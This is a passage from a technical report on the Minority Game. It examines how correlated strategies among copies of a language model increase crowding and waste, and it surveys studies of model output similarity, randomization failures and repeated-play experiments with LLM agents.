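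Private experience might also separate the copies. In the experiment by Chong and colleagues, each agent saw its own past choices and payoffs, which gave it some basis for developing a habit different from the others'. But a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed between rounds, so the copies can learn only from the records they receive, whereas Q-learners update their own estimates. The copies may also have too little time to separate, because simulated populations often need many rounds to settle into different roles, and a sudden fall in prices may give trading agents only a few.

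## What changes when agents' strategies are correlated instead of independently drawn?

The effect of correlation depends on whether the similar strategies belong to one agent or to different agents. When each agent's own two strategies are similar, the agent reacts less to past results, and a crowded population wastes less. But agents that hold the same strategies as each other vote together, and the waste can grow with the number of copies. Sharing a base model creates this second kind of similarity, though physicists have worked out the effects of the first in more detail.

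### When an agent's own strategies are alike

Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, varied how closely each agent's two strategies resemble each other. Each agent draws its first strategy at random, independently of the other agents. It then draws the second so that, for each history, the two strategies give the same side with probability c. The standard game has c = 1/2, because two random strategies agree half the time. At c = 1 an agent's two strategies are identical, so switching between them changes nothing. At c = 0 they are opposites, so the agent can change sides after any history by switching.

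Raising c commits more agents to a side after each history and leaves fewer who can move to offset them. The balance between committed and mobile agents sets the efficiency transition in the standard game, so changing c moves the transition. Galla and Sherrington, in *Strategy correlations and timing of adaptation in Minority Games*, give an equation for its position in very large populations, which has these solutions:

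| How often an agent's two strategies agree (c) | Critical α |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 25% of histories | 0.56 |
| 50% (the standard game) | 0.3374 |
| 75% | 0.16 |
| Always | No transition, and waste stays at chance |

When each agent's strategies are opposed, the game reaches the transition at one agent per possible history. The standard game reaches it at about three agents per history, and a game in which each agent's strategies agree on 75% of histories reaches it at about six.

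Challet and colleagues write that the case of exact opposites has no transition, because at any α no agent is ever committed to a side and the history never predicts the winner. Galla and Sherrington place a transition at α = 1, because the strategies' starting scores affect the waste only below that point. Both papers report that, when agents update their scores after every round, the waste above α = 1 is the same as if agents chose at random.

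The timing of those updates mattered. When all agents updated their scores together after many rounds, opposed strategies kept waste above chance even beyond α = 1. At α = 1, Galla and Sherrington's two approximations, which seem to bracket the simulations, give volatility ratios of about 2.2 and 3.2. When each agent instead reconsidered its strategy at its own random times, waste above the transition returned to chance. Agents with independently drawn strategies can therefore crowd because they all reconsider at once.

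Manuca and colleagues found that in the crowded phase an agent also does better when its own strategies are similar to each other, because it stays out of the surges.

None of this describes copies of a model, because an AI agent's range of responses doesn't determine how many of its competitors resemble it. A versatile agent may compete with thousands of copies of itself, and an agent with a narrow set of responses may have no close counterpart.

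### When different agents choose alike

The cost of similar choices follows from the formula for ρ given with the coin-toss benchmark, which comes from squaring the net vote. The square contains N terms in which a choice multiplies itself, and each of these equals 1. The other N(N − 1) terms multiply the choices of two different agents, and they average ρ if every agent picks both sides equally often. Therefore

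σ² = N + N(N − 1)ρ, so σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

For balanced choices, ρ is also twice the share of rounds in which two agents agree, minus 1. Among 101 agents this gives:

| How often two agents agree | ρ | Volatility ratio | Typical net vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | 2 | 14 |
| 62.5% | 0.25 | 26 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 101 | 101 |

The formula doesn't contain α, so any positive ρ makes the agents do worse than chance, however long their memory. If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the waste per agent grows almost in proportion to the population. Agents do better than chance only when ρ is negative, and even a perfect split in every round corresponds to a ρ of just −1/N. For 101 agents, ρ must therefore lie between −0.01 and 0 for them to beat chance.

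Recent work uses the same formula for groups of agents that vote or pool their answers. Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ the design effect, because it measures how much less information a sample provides when its members resemble one another. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) divides N by this factor to get an effective population, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, 101 agents balance one another only as well as about four independent agents would, and a million agents would do no better. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same correction to teams of language-model agents.

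However, the formula doesn't explain where the correlation comes from. It also holds in the standard game, where agents draw their strategies independently. With 101 agents and m = 2, crowd–anticrowd theory gives a ratio of 8.3, which implies a ρ of about 0.07. These agents' choices became correlated because they learned from the same record. A positive ρ among copies of a model could come from that kind of learning or from strategies that were correlated at the start. In the experiment by Chong and colleagues, the eleven agents on one frontier model had a ρ of 0.16 and a ratio of 2.59, which fits the formula but doesn't show which of the two caused the correlation.

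The formula also assumes balanced choices. Suppose 101 agents decide independently, but each picks side 1 in 60% of rounds. Their ρ is zero, and the variance of the net vote is slightly below what coin-tossing would give. But side 1 leads by about 20 votes on average, so the average squared net vote is five times the coin-tossing value. Copies of a model could produce this effect if they tend to prefer whichever option comes first, and measuring ρ alone would not detect it.

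### Sharing a rule is not the same as sharing choices

Copies that follow the same rule can choose differently if each randomizes privately, as in the rule proposed by Dhar and colleagues. Suppose the model favors one side in each round, and each copy independently picks that side with probability q. If the model favors each side equally often over time, the correlation between two copies' choices is (2q − 1)². This is 0 when q is 50%, 0.25 when q is 75% and 0.96 when q is 99%.

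The same ρ can also describe different failures. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), agents with the same base model and prompt often make the same systematic errors. The paper represents this by letting all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and act independently the rest of the time. If 101 players of the Minority Game behave this way with ρ = 0.25, they all pick the same side in a quarter of the rounds, so nobody wins those rounds. In the other rounds, they do as well as coin-flippers.

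Now suppose each agent follows the model's favored side 75% of the time. Every round then splits about 76 to 25. Both populations have a volatility ratio of 26, but the first averages about 35 winners per round and the second about 25. The first usually does fine but occasionally fails completely, while the second does badly in every round. For a bank or an exchange worried about a sudden crash, the occasional complete failures could matter more than the average waste.

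### Blocs of exact copies

A fixed ρ leaves out the learning that makes the crowded phase interesting. The following derivation includes learning and uses only the rules of the game. It is original to this report, not a published result.

Suppose the population consists of G blocs, with G odd, and each bloc contains k exact copies of one agent. The copies in a bloc have the same two strategies, the same scores and the same coin-toss results when breaking ties. The total number of agents is N = Gk.

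1. The members of a bloc always choose the same side, so the bloc acts as one player whose vote counts k times.
2. Counting every vote k times doesn't change which side is smaller. The winning sides, the history and the scores are therefore the same as in a standard game with G players.
3. The net vote is k times as large as in that game, so its variance is k² times as large.
4. Dividing the variance by Gk agents instead of G players leaves one factor of k.

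The result is

σ²/N = k × (the volatility ratio of a standard game with G players).

The second factor comes from the Savit curve at 2^m/G rather than 2^m/N. Copying therefore multiplies the waste by k and moves the game to a point on the curve where α is k times as large.

Take 101 blocs of ten copies, or 1,010 agents in all, and compare them with 1,010 agents who draw their strategies independently. Hart and Johnson's theory supplies the values for the crowded phase, and Galla and Sherrington's formula those above the transition:

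| Memory | Independent agents: α | Independent agents: ratio | Blocs: 2^m/G | Blocs: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0.004 | About 83 | 0.04 | 10 × 8.3 = 83 |
| m = 6 | 0.06 | Roughly 5 | 0.63 | 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 |
| m = 10 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 10.1 | 10 × 0.90 = 9.0 |
| Very long | Very large | 1 | Very large | 10 × 1 = 10 |

At m = 2, sorting the agents into blocs of ten that copy the same strategies makes no difference. The curve falls as 1/α here, so a tenfold increase in α divides the ratio by ten, which cancels the factor of ten from copying. Independent agents already crowd just as much. Eight strategies represent the whole set well, and an agent can draw two of them in 64 ways, so about 16 of the 1,010 agents hold each combination even without copying.

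At m = 6, copying reduces the waste. A population of 1,010 independent agents is crowded, while 101 players with this memory coordinate about as well as the standard game allows. If the 1,010 agents instead form 101 blocs of ten, they waste less than the independent agents, even after the 101-player figure is multiplied by ten to account for bloc size. The figure for the independent agents is only rough, but simulations of imitation also find an improvement in this region.

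At m = 10 the effect reverses. Independent agents coordinate well and waste about a third as much as coin-flippers. The blocs waste nine times as much as coin-flippers, about 26 times as much as the independent agents. With a very long memory, independent agents do no better than chance, and copying increases the waste exactly tenfold.

The last figure also follows from the formula for ρ. When the memory is very long, different blocs choose almost independently, so only copies are correlated. Each agent has nine copies among the other 1,009 agents, which makes the average ρ about 0.009. This raises the ratio from 1 to 10, even though someone who sampled random pairs of agents would find almost no correlation.

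The crowded phase is a poor guide to the danger of shared models. Copying adds the least crowding there, because independent agents already behave like copies, and the most in the region where the standard theory predicts good coordination.

### How few blocs are too few

The two sides must differ by at least one bloc, or k agents, so the volatility ratio is at least k/G, or N/G². Blocs of exact copies can therefore match coin-flippers only if the number of blocs is at least the square root of the population, which means at least 32 blocs for 1,010 agents.

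Suppose 1,011 agents are split equally among three models, and copies of the same model always make the same choice. At best, one bloc wins and two lose, so at least two thirds of the agents lose every round. The squared difference between the sizes of the two sides, divided by the number of agents, is at least 112, however the blocs adapt to one another. If all the agents use the same model, they all choose the same side and lose every round.

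Real market shares would be unequal. If the blocs choose independently, the ratio is N times the sum of their squared shares of the population. Economists call that sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how concentrated an industry is. For three models with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 0.345. If more than half of the agents use the same model and its copies all choose alike, those agents always lose because they are the majority.

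These figures are upper limits on the effect of sharing a model, because they are calculated as if every copy made the same choice in every round.

### What separates the copies

In the version of the game used by Hart and Johnson, each agent tosses its own coin when its strategies are tied, so the copies in a bloc split between the tied strategies. Each strategy's score depends only on the public record, so it is the same for every copy. Once one strategy takes the lead, the copies all use the same strategy again.

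When every agent holds every possible strategy, all the agents are identical. If they also shared tie-breaks, they would always choose together, and the ratio would be N. Private coins make them split about evenly in half of the rounds, which lowers the ratio to the (N + 1)/2 that Manuca and colleagues calculated. Ties are rarer with longer memories, so private coins lower the ratio less.

Different data can do more to make copies choose independently. If two copies with the same strategy see different histories, they look up different rows of the table and agree only by chance. Suppose the memory is long and each copy independently misreads the history in 10% of rounds, looking up a random row when it does. Both copies read it correctly in 81% of rounds, so their correlation falls from 1 to 0.81. For blocs of ten, the volatility ratio falls only from 10 to about 8.3. Each copy would have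 to misread the history in about two thirds of rounds to bring the ratio below 2.

To choose differently, the copies would have to see inputs that differ by more than slight noise. Two trading firms that give a model the same prices and a little private research may still get similar answers. Private data reduce crowding only to the extent that they change the model's choice.

Agents stay separated only if the differences between them last more than a few rounds, like the unequal scores of Challet and Zhang's clones or the Q-learners' separate estimates.

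### Agents that imitate one another

Physicists have also studied agents that start out different and become alike by imitation. In *Social organization in the Minority Game model*, Slanina placed the players in a line where each can see the wealth of the neighbor on its left. A fraction p of the players are potential imitators, which copy their neighbor's action whenever the neighbor is richer and give it 5% of their gains as a fee. Everyone else uses their own two strategies. Since the neighbor may also be imitating someone, stretches of the line end up following one leader and acting as a single player.

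With 1,001 players and memories m of 5, 6 and 7, α is between about 0.03 and 0.13, so these games start in the crowded phase. Some imitation reduced the waste, but beyond a certain level of imitation the waste rose again. This level was lower for longer memories. At m = 7, waste was significantly higher when every player was a potential imitator than when none were.

The bloc formula accounts for this pattern. Forming groups at first relieves crowding by reducing the number of independent players, but once the groups are large, the factor of k outweighs that relief. With longer memories, this happens at smaller group sizes because the game starts out less crowded. Slanina also found that imitation raised the minimum of the Savit curve and moved it to a lower α. In the uncrowded phase, the curves for different levels of imitation coincided when both axes were rescaled, as they would for equal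 blocs.

In the crowded phase, the waste was below the rescaled curve, and further below it with more imitation. Unlike the blocs, the model's groups vary in size, and an imitator returns to its own strategies when it becomes richer than its neighbor. These differences could explain the lower waste.

*Harms and benefits from social imitation*, a later paper by Slanina, argues that grouping agents together can improve a crowded game, and compares the groups to investors who follow consulting companies and investment funds. On this view, a few thousand traders could do better by delegating to a hundred different advisers than by all trading for themselves. The benefit depends on having many advisers who disagree.

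By contrast, Cajueiro and De Camargo, in *Minority game with local interactions due to the presence of herding behavior*, found far more waste than in the standard game. Each of 101 agents used the highest-scoring strategy held by itself or its neighbors in a network. Waste increased most in the uncrowded phase, because agents used only a small share of the many strategies available. With the densest network, a longer memory no longer reduced waste in part of the crowded region.

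The two models probably disagree because their agents copy different things. Slanina's imitators follow a particular player, who still has only two strategies, so separate groups keep using different strategies. Cajueiro and De Camargo's agents copy whichever strategy has the best score, so neighbors converge on the same one. An agent with 16 neighbors effectively chooses among 34 strategies instead of two.

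Giving agents more strategies makes crowding worse in the standard game too. Challet and colleagues calculate that the critical α rises by about 0.5 for each strategy added to every agent's set. This fits Cajueiro and De Camargo's finding that imitation raised the critical α, although in Slanina's model the minimum moved to a lower α. The calculation doesn't explain why the critical α was almost the same in all of Cajueiro and De Camargo's networks, but overlapping neighborhoods may be part of the reason.

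Sharing a base model could resemble either kind of imitation. If firms give their copies different and lasting instructions, each group of copies may act like one of Slanina's groups, with its own habits. If every copy can use the same wide range of methods and picks whichever has worked best lately, the population looks more like Cajueiro and De Camargo's. A more capable model could then increase crowding, since it gives every agent more strategies to switch between.

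### Copies among agents that are different

In the cases so far, every agent belonged to a bloc or a group of imitators. A group of copies does less harm to the population when the other agents are independent, because those agents can learn to choose the side opposite the copies. Their choices are then negatively correlated with the copies' choices, so the average correlation ρ over all pairs can stay close to zero even if the copies always agree.

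Challet and colleagues analyze a related case in which some agents, called producers, trade for business reasons and always follow one fixed strategy. The adaptive agents, called speculators, look for patterns in the producers' behaviour and trade against them. As long as the speculators can offset the whole pattern, the producers break even on average. Once there are too many producers for that, the producers' average losses grow as more join, and some speculators start to profit.

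It takes far fewer producers to reach the limit if they are alike. Independent producers partly cancel one another, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, while that of identical producers grows in proportion to it. For a simulated game with 641 speculators with opposed strategies and 256 possible histories, the paper's formulas put the limit at about 465 independent producers, but only about 21 identical ones.

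## How alike are copies of a model, and can they differ when it pays?

Copies of a base model often give the same answer, and rewarding them for differing makes this less common but leaves their choices far from independent. In an experiment with 16 models, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time when nothing depended on it, and 27% of the time when they were rewarded only for answering differently. Two people matched 14% and 4% of the time, respectively.

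### Shared mistakes

Many measurements compare different models, not copies of the same one. How often two models agree is a weak measure of how alike they are, because accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

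When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A firm that switches to a rival developer's best model may therefore still make many of the same mistakes as its competitors.

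Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview.

Counting only errors misses some of the agreement that causes crowding. If two trading agents both correctly conclude that a share is cheap, they both buy it, just as they would if they had both reached that conclusion wrongly.

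### Open-ended answers and price forecasts

Similarity is harder to measure when a question has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average score above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

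Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores lack a fair comparison. Answers to the same request look alike even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell from the scores whether models are more alike than people. Schaeffer and colleagues did find strong concentration in one case. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

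McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, had eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China predict the prices of nine stocks and two index funds over periods from a day to a year. The median covariance was positive for every pair of models, meaning that their predictions tended to move together, and daily predictions were the most alike. The lowest average correlation for any pair was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral.

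However, the correlations probably overstate how often the models would buy or sell together. Every prompt included the stock's previous price, and McClellan's formula for the correlation uses predicted prices, not predicted changes. Forecasts that start from the same price will correlate even if one model predicts a rise and another a fall. The effect should be strongest over a single day, when prices move least.

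Shared information can make even different models agree. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents with web access forecast all 104 matches and rarely disagreed about the result. Their probabilities closely followed the betting odds. The Gemini agent's forecasts differed most from the odds, and it was the only one that rarely cited them.

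### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Dividing the number of agents by the design effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, gives the effective number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For forecasters, ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. If every agent's errors have the same variance, averaging the forecasts divides that variance by N_eff instead of N.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to agents betting in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast. Each question had one true and one false answer. They also tested models outside the market and found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Solving 10/(1 + 9ρ) = 1.4 gives ρ of about 0.68, which matches the average error correlation they measured across four model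 families.

Adding copies to the market didn't improve its accuracy, as the formula predicts. At ρ = 0.68, even an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to only about 1.5 independent agents. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the market grew from 5 to 40 agents, while a single agent alone got 70% right.

Begin and colleagues also tried several ways of making the errors less alike:

| Agents | Error correlation (ρ) | Ten agents are worth |
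|---|---|---|
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| The same at temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Copies with ten different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert | 0.44 | About 2 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its words. Raising it to 1.5 reduced ρ to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 69% to 62%.

Part of the correlation comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers evaluators preferred. ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion. These models are small by current standards, and the questions deal with popular misconceptions, which may make errors unusually alike.

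Larger models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences and were equivalent to about two independent models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula gives the exact reduction in error only if every agent's errors have the same variance.

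An error correlation also differs from the action correlation in the Minority Game. These forecasters are rewarded for being right and are not penalized for agreeing. Using 0.68 as the action correlation would give 101 agents a volatility ratio of 69, but that assumes they would agree just as much when agreeing was penalized.

### When a different answer earns the reward

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much incentives change agreement. They put 12 open-ended questions to 16 models and 301 people, asking, for example, for a city, a color or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and the rest for giving a different one. Partners couldn't communicate. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition, with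 no memory of its other answers.

| Partners | Same answer, no incentive | Same answer, matching rewarded | Same answer, differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The incentive to differ cut agreement between copies by more than half. But the copies agreed so often without it that, even with it, they still agreed almost twice as often as people who had no such incentive.

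Agreement rates varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they were rewarded for differing, slightly more than when they had no incentive. Without Gemma, the average would be about 23% instead of 27%. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time, and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. All 16 models still did worse than people. The data come from November 2025, so the experiment doesn't cover the newest models.

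These percentages don't translate directly to the Minority Game, because the chance of agreement depends on the number of options. If two copies choose independently with the same probabilities, their chance of agreeing is the sum of the squared probabilities. That is 1% with 100 equally likely cities, but at least 50% with the game's two sides. The experiment's other finding does carry over: the copies' choices stay concentrated on the same few answers even when they would do better by differing.

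Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of separating the copies:

- **Temperature.** Agreement fell at each model's highest setting and rose at its lowest. Even at the highest setting, people were better at differing. The copies also became worse at matching when matching paid.

- **Personas.** Each model answered as 50 different people, with ages, occupations and other details taken from the human participants. This made its answers more like theirs, but copies still agreed more than people when differing paid. Between different models, personas didn't reduce agreement any further.

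- **Information about the partner.** Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

- **An explicit procedure.** Each model listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. Two copies doing this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the main experiment.

When one copy used the list and the other answered as before, agreement fell to 4%, the same as between two people. So giving the copies different procedures worked better than telling both to randomize. But someone has to decide which copy does what, and competing firms have no obvious way to arrange that.

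Pairs of models that gave similar answers in the first condition, which had no incentives, also tended to agree more often in the third, which rewarded them for differing. Ordinary similarity tests are therefore useful for comparing models, even though they overstate how much the models will agree when differing is rewarded.

### Copies that know they are facing copies

In theory, knowing that the other player is an exact copy should help a lot. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models agents that treat their own decision as evidence of what similar agents will do. If the agents are exact copies, each should choose the strategy that works best when all of them use it. In a simple game that rewards differing, that strategy is to pick at random with equal odds. But exact copies are rare in practice, according to the paper, because they need the same base model, numerical precision, prompt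 and surrounding software.

Ballestero and colleagues' experiment suggests that models don't reliably act on this reasoning. When the models learned that their partner was a copy, they mentioned randomizing more often in their written reasoning, but their answers barely changed.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* told each of 13 models that the other players ran on the same model, then had them play various single-round games. It scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff at a Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. In common-interest games, where everyone gains from making the same choice, most models scored above 0. In anti-coordination games, where players gain from choosing differently, several open-weight models scored below −0.5. In a two-option game that rewards players only when they differ, a score of −0.5 would mean that copies chose the same option 75% of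 the time, compared with 50% for players who flipped coins.

The two models that ran on their developers' own servers, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. Private randomization can't explain a score this high, because two copies choosing with the same odds can at best match the Nash benchmark in a simple game of this kind. Something must have distinguished the copies. The paper describes them as having no player number to break the tie, but it also says the experiment queried them as Player 1 and Player 2. If those labels appeared in the prompts, a capable model could have used them to decide which copy took which role.

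Such labels don't always help. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to divide a set of targets between them without exchanging messages. At temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness, they never completed the task, even when their prompts openly made one the leader and the other the follower.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* also included congestion games for groups of four to six agents, in which the payoff falls as more agents use the same resource. Of the paper's games, these are the most like the Minority Game. With two options, eight of the open-weight models scored below the Nash benchmark, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5. The two hosted models didn't play the group games because of the cost, so their success with one partner may not extend to larger groups.

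### Why copies keep choosing alike

Copies choose alike partly because the same options stand out to all of them. Game theorists call such options focal points. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris without a plan might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models often match one another by relying on cues such as an option's position in a list. Models from the same family matched more often. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve matching, and one model often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in a shuffled list.

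Focal points can also lead copies to the same answer when they are trying to differ. When models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment had an incentive to differ, most of their written reasoning was about avoiding obvious answers and finding obscure ones. Copies that reason this way may reject the same obvious answers and settle on the same obscure one. Asked for any positive number, models with no incentive chose 7 in 37% of cases. With an incentive to differ, they chose 7 in 15% of cases, and it was still their most common answer.

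If two copies make the same forecast of each other's choice and both act on it, the forecast turns out wrong, as in Arthur's bar problem. In *Theory of Scene*, agents correctly predicted their teammate's target more than 90% of the time when they had to choose the same one, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. Prompting agents to make these predictions still improved their results, because even an imperfect guess was sometimes enough to lead them to different targets.

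The other cause is that language models are poor at randomizing. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models to flip a fair coin. At a temperature of 1.0, the models answered heads between 81% and 100% of the time, with GPT-4 at 89%. Two copies with GPT-4's bias would agree on about 80% of flips, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. When asked for a sequence of eight flips, most models switched between heads and tails about five times, even at higher temperatures, while a fair coin switches 3.5 times on average.

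Raising the temperature has a limited effect on how often copies differ, because it only flattens the probabilities the model already assigns. At temperature T, the odds between two words are the temperature-1 odds raised to the power 1/T. If a model favors heads by 99 to 1, a temperature of 1.5 reduces this to about 21 to 1, and two copies still agree about 91% of the time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg couldn't usefully go higher, because the models began to produce random text.

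People aren't good at randomizing either. In the studies that Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite, about 80% of people's imagined sequences of coin flips begin with heads. Ballestero and colleagues' participants probably differed because they brought different tastes and experiences to each question. Copies of a model lack that source of variety, so they depend much more on randomizing well.

The models in the coin-flip study are old, but newer ones still have trouble randomizing. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on games with known solutions. 99% of the time, the model chose an action that no alternative would beat, but it didn't randomize as the equilibrium requires. Both can be true because when an equilibrium involves randomizing, several actions are equally good, so a player can always choose a good one and still be predictable. This may not hurt a single player whose opponent plays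 the equilibrium, but copies that all favor the same action would crowd onto it.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separates the skill of choosing the right probabilities from the skill of carrying them out. It used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without help, models almost always played the same option, and more reasoning didn't fix this. Even when the instructions specified the probabilities, the models usually chose the more likely option. With access to an outside random number generator, every model carried out the specified probabilities closely. But when models had to choose the probabilities themselves, some stopped using the generator as their own prize for one option grew. A firm that gives its agent a random number generator therefore also has to make sure the agent uses it.

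### What a single round leaves out

Copies are least likely to choose differently in one-shot tests, because they have nearly identical prompts and no history. Only sampling and any labels in their prompts can make their choices differ. Testing whether private records would also make copies diverge, as different rewards did for the Q-learners, takes many rounds. *LoopBench* (2025), for example, has identical agents choose between two colors for 15 rounds while trying to differ from their neighbors. The agents can see past choices and write private notes, which gives them a chance to notice that they keep switching together.

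Repetition can also make crowding worse. The cycle behind the crowded phase arises when copies react to a public record of past rounds, so one-shot tests can't produce it. These tests can measure how alike copies are at the start, but not whether learning then raises or lowers the correlation.

The way models handle their own past choices could help copies split evenly or keep them uneven. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, models that saw their past choices tended to alternate, fill quotas or repeat themselves instead of choosing independently each time. Copies that start with different choices and keep repeating them could form a stable and fairly even split. If 101 copies start with a 60–41 split and all alternate, the split stays at 60–41 and the majority changes sides each round.

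Reasoning about the problem doesn't guarantee a solution either. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players try to choose the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers numbered differently. If both switch to the lever the other just chose, they swap places, so one has to switch while the other stays. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this problem and proposed a rule. Under the rule, a player starts on lever 1, switches to the other player's lever if it has a higher number than their own, and otherwise stays. The rule fails if both players follow it. Unless they start on the same lever, each sees the other on a higher number, so both switch and they swap places. Each then sees the other on lever 1, a lower number, so both stay for the rest of the game.

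## What happens when language models play the Minority Game repeatedly?

When copies of a model play repeatedly, they can do much worse than coin-flippers, and they don't reliably learn to split up from seeing the results of past rounds. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted about two and a half times as much as coin-flippers would, and 50 copies of a GPT model wasted up to 45 times as much in a similar game. However, eleven copies of a weaker Gemini model did no worse than chance. The copies that did badly seem to have failed by sticking to a shared rule, which isn't how agents fail in the crowded phase.

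### A stronger and a weaker model

Chong and colleagues put eleven agents in each game. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro (the frontier agents) and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the secondary agents). Each agent saw the winning sides and its own record for the last three rounds. Agents gained one point for each win and lost one for each loss. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and only the last 50 counted.

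They compared the results with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that after a certain history the secondary agents lean toward one side, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Each frontier agent recognizes this and chooses the opposite side with probability q. Count a vote for the crowd's side as +1 and a vote against it as −1. A secondary agent's vote then averages 2ε, and a frontier agent's averages −(2q − 1). If frontier agents make up a share f of the population, the average vote is

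D = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While D is positive, the crowd's side usually has the majority, so frontier agents gain by opposing it. They stop gaining when D reaches zero, at a threshold share of

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the average vote is 0.2 for secondary agents and −0.6 for frontier agents. One frontier agent therefore offsets three secondary agents, so the threshold is a 25% share of frontier agents. The threshold is lower when the frontier model is more reliable, falling to about 17% at q = 1.

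Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether frontier agents take account of one another. If they all keep opposing the crowd, they become the majority, which Chong and colleagues call herding. The frontier advantage is the frontier agents' average payoff minus the secondary agents'. In a large population, herding changes it from 2q − 1 + 2ε to −(2q − 1 + 2ε), or from +0.8 to −0.8 in the example.

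The alternative is sharing, in which just enough frontier agents oppose the crowd to fill the minority side. In a population of 100 with 50 agents of each kind, about 20 secondary agents already choose the less popular side, which leaves room for about 30 frontier agents. Those 30 win and the other 20 frontier agents lose, so frontier agents average +0.2 and secondary agents −0.2. The advantage is 0.4, or 2ε/f in general. It shrinks as f grows but never becomes negative. It also doesn't depend on q, so a more capable model would gain nothing more.

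### What the eleven agents did

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from games with only secondary agents, and q at 0.737 from games with one frontier agent. With these values, the threshold is 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven. The predictions below are for a group of that size, where chance decides many rounds and the advantage changes more gradually.

| Frontier agents | Runs | Frontier payoff | Secondary payoff | Advantage | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts | Volatility ratio |
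|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | −0.26 | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | 1.60 |
| 11 | 2 | −0.40 | – | – | – | – | 2.59 |

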